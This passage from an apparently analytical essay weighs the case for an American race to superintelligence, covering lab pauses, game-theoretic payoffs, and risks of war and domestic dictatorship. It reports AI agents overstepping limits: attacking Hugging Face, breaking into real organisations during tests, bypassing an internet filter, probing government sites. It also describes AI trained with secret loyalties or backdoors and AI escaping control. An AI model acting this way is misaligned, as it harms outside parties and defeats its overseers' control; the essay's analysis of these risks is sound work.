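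If China isn't racing, an American lead should also be easier to get. Gwern remarks that it is easy to win a race when only one side is running. A supporter of the long lead that Aschenbrenner recommends could say that this is the best time to build it. But the lead would last only if China didn't respond, and China would likely respond to a declared national effort to dominate the world through superintelligence.

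### Will the leader use its lead for safety?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence on this premise. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's delays. Anthropic also announced pauses (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September OpenAI reportedly paused training again (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*) and shelved a new model (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

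| Company and date of the news | What it stopped or delayed | Reported cause or background |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability; higher-risk training exercises, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
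| OpenAI, 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | An agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the Associated Press (2026) gave a different reason for the third decision, linking it to incidents over the summer. All the reported causes concern the companies' own systems. China is not among the reported reasons to stop or to start again soon.

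These decisions partly support the premise. Both companies gave up time even though American competitors could carry on, which suggests that competition does not always defeat caution. OpenAI also set no end date for its September pause and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

But the pauses with a known length were short. Two weeks is about a twelfth of a six-month lead, whereas Aschenbrenner imagines a country using six months of a two-year lead. The companies also acted mostly after their systems had done something alarming. A lead is most valuable if its holder will use it to pause after an ambiguous warning, before anything has gone badly wrong, as in Aschenbrenner's example of officials who want to delay a training run. No one had to choose between pausing and losing the lead to China, either. Anthropic's February change to its safety policy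 suggests that a company may be less willing to pause when a competitor is close.

A promise to spend resources on safety can also fail without any emergency. OpenAI created a team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that the company had not kept its promise.

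In Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would decide how to use the lead. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They note that in early 2025 its cost-cutting office targeted for dismissal all federal employees on probation, including most of those working on AI. The voluntary accord of September 2026 and the talks with China suggest that the administration has since become somewhat more interested in safety. But Trump's refusal to slow down that September suggests that the government would not have given up much of its lead.

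Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to stop matters so much. A developer's *capability frontier* is how powerful its AI is, and its *safety range* is how powerful an AI it can handle safely. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows when the frontier is about to pass it. A developer that finds it has reached the limit must hold back. If competition prevents this, even accurate tests are of little use.

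They add that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before a more powerful one replaces it.

A supporter can answer that a country should race through the harmless levels and slow down at the dangerous ones. Amodei takes roughly this view when he says a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little. The plan is sensible if developers can tell where danger begins and stop there. In July 2026, OpenAI found out what its agents could do only after they had attacked another company.

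### Does victory by a democracy prevent authoritarian rule?

A democracy that wins the race starts with courts, elections, a free press and soldiers who may refuse illegal orders. China has much weaker checks on its rulers, so it is reasonable to think that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be less likely than a Chinese one to end in dictatorship. But the argument for racing is often presented as if the American risk were zero.

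Aschenbrenner worries about a company seizing power, and Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he fears. Rendall and colleagues use this concern to challenge the case for a healthy lead. If superintelligence makes lasting totalitarian rule possible, they argue, an American monopoly could give that power to a dictator at home.

In discussing how such a takeover could happen, Amadori and colleagues quote a study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who describe AI systems with secret loyalties. A few people inside a project could train a system to look law-abiding while it worked for them. Since every copy has the same training, a few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce with the same hidden loyalty. An engineer or a foreign hacker might also insert a back door.

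Democracy could also decline without a coup. Amadori and colleagues describe an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare AI with oil. Rulers of oil states can raise money without an educated, productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedom. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does most of the work, rich democracies could come to resemble oil states. They call this the "intelligence curse". Any country that automated its economy would face this danger, even one that had stayed out of the race, so it counts against racing only to the extent that racing makes it worse.

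The break-even formula ignores the risk of dictatorship at home, because it counts every outcome except catastrophe and rival victory as acceptable. If racing adds 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk and averts 20 points of rival-victory risk, the formula favors racing when R is below 0.75. That threshold would stay the same even if racing also added some risk of a permanent dictatorship at home that was as bad as the rival's.

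| Added risk of dictatorship at home | Racing is better if R is below |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.75 |
| 10 points | 0.5 |
| 16 points | −0.25 |
| 20 points or more | No value of R is low enough, if both dictatorships are worse than an acceptable outcome |

Believing that dictatorship is very bad does not strengthen the case for racing in the last row, because it also makes the risk of permanent tyranny at home matter more.

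Safeguards might keep the figure far below 20 points. A coalition of several democracies, as Amodei proposes, would spread control among governments that could watch each other, and outside evaluators could look for secret loyalties. These are good ideas, but racing encourages secrecy and centralisation, which make them harder to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation and public debate take time, while a race gives developers a reason to hide what they are doing. A single secret government project also has fewer outsiders able to notice a plot than an industry with several companies and public evaluators.

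### Three cases against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is the most complete general argument against racing. It argues that racing creates more risk, and prevents less, than its supporters think. It also shows how each step of the argument affects a state's payoffs.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | A state races alone | Both race | A state holds back alone |
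|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the third step, but this is true only of strict dominance. At that point a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so racing never leaves it worse off. The case for restraint depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three.

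Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to take the numbers seriously beyond their order, but the order matters too. They rank holding back alone below a race between both sides, although they mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If they applied that judgment and gave a payoff of 2 to a state that held back alone, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. They are therefore fairly generous to supporters of racing in their published payoffs.

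They also argue that racing increases several dangers at once, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI, and a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse. Solving misalignment removes only the danger of AI takeover. Small increases in each danger can add up. If there are five independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. If racing raises each danger to 7%, the total rises to about 30%.

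A supporter of racing can object that some of these dangers should be counted elsewhere. Misuse of AI by a victorious China is part of rival victory, which racing is supposed to make less likely, and a gradual transfer of power to AI might happen at any speed of development. The supporter can also deny that cooperation is worth 5 if nobody can verify it. If racing while the other side holds back were worth 6, the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

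In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States might lose a race, start a war, or lose control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the three authors, so the paper is not a fully independent case. The chance of losing means that racing does less to prevent a rival's victory, and the chance of losing control adds to the risk of catastrophe. The formula mostly leaves out war, but Rendall and colleagues describe in detail how a race could cause one.

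Governments short of time in a crisis might let AI make nuclear decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to help launch a retaliatory strike if commanders had been killed, is a precedent for automating part of the process. Adversaries might manipulate such an AI. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and expect to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its weapons. And a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might fire first even if that fear was mistaken.

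A supporter can answer that AI could also reduce the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it might help governments monitor arms control and avoid misjudgments. In the collection that contains Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could stabilize relations between the powers. It is unclear which effect would be larger, so hurrying deployment in a tense period seems unwise.

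Rendall and colleagues also warn of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious of many actors decides the outcome for all. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The danger is an argument for international rules, but it also helps the case for racing, because if someone reckless will go ahead whatever careful countries do, restraint by one careful country prevents less harm. Rendall and colleagues' best answer is that the same process can spread good ideas, including the solutions to misalignment that they want states to share.

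Mateusz focuses on the benefit of racing. He separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can get such an AI soon enough to justify the effort. He says many advocates take both for granted when they argue about whether to race, but he doubts the second. If it is false, a race may end in a stand-off between better-armed rivals or in an American lead too small to be decisive.

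His historical examples are uneven. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which a much stronger United States failed to impose its will. But American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, and failed later when they tried to build lasting replacements. The examples show that it is hard to govern a defeated country, which is relevant to rival victory, but a government with superintelligent police and surveillance might find it easier. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven away outsiders. As he partly concedes, India has no strong reason to conquer it.

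He is more persuasive about sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, took years of preparation and detailed intelligence about its target. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and would guard its AI projects closely if it were behind. An American lead of a few months might be too short to prepare such an attack, even with AI writing the code.

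Mateusz's most important point is that AI may be able to destabilise civilisation or escape control before it can give one country reliable power over another. Racing would then increase the risk of catastrophe and do very little to reduce the risk of a rival's victory, so R would have to be very low to justify it. A supporter of racing can reply that a modest chance of a decisive advantage is enough if racing adds little danger, and that this chance has risen since Mateusz wrote in early 2025. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the growing role of AI in AI engineering may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If they are right, both a decisive advantage and losing control of the AI that provides it are more plausible.
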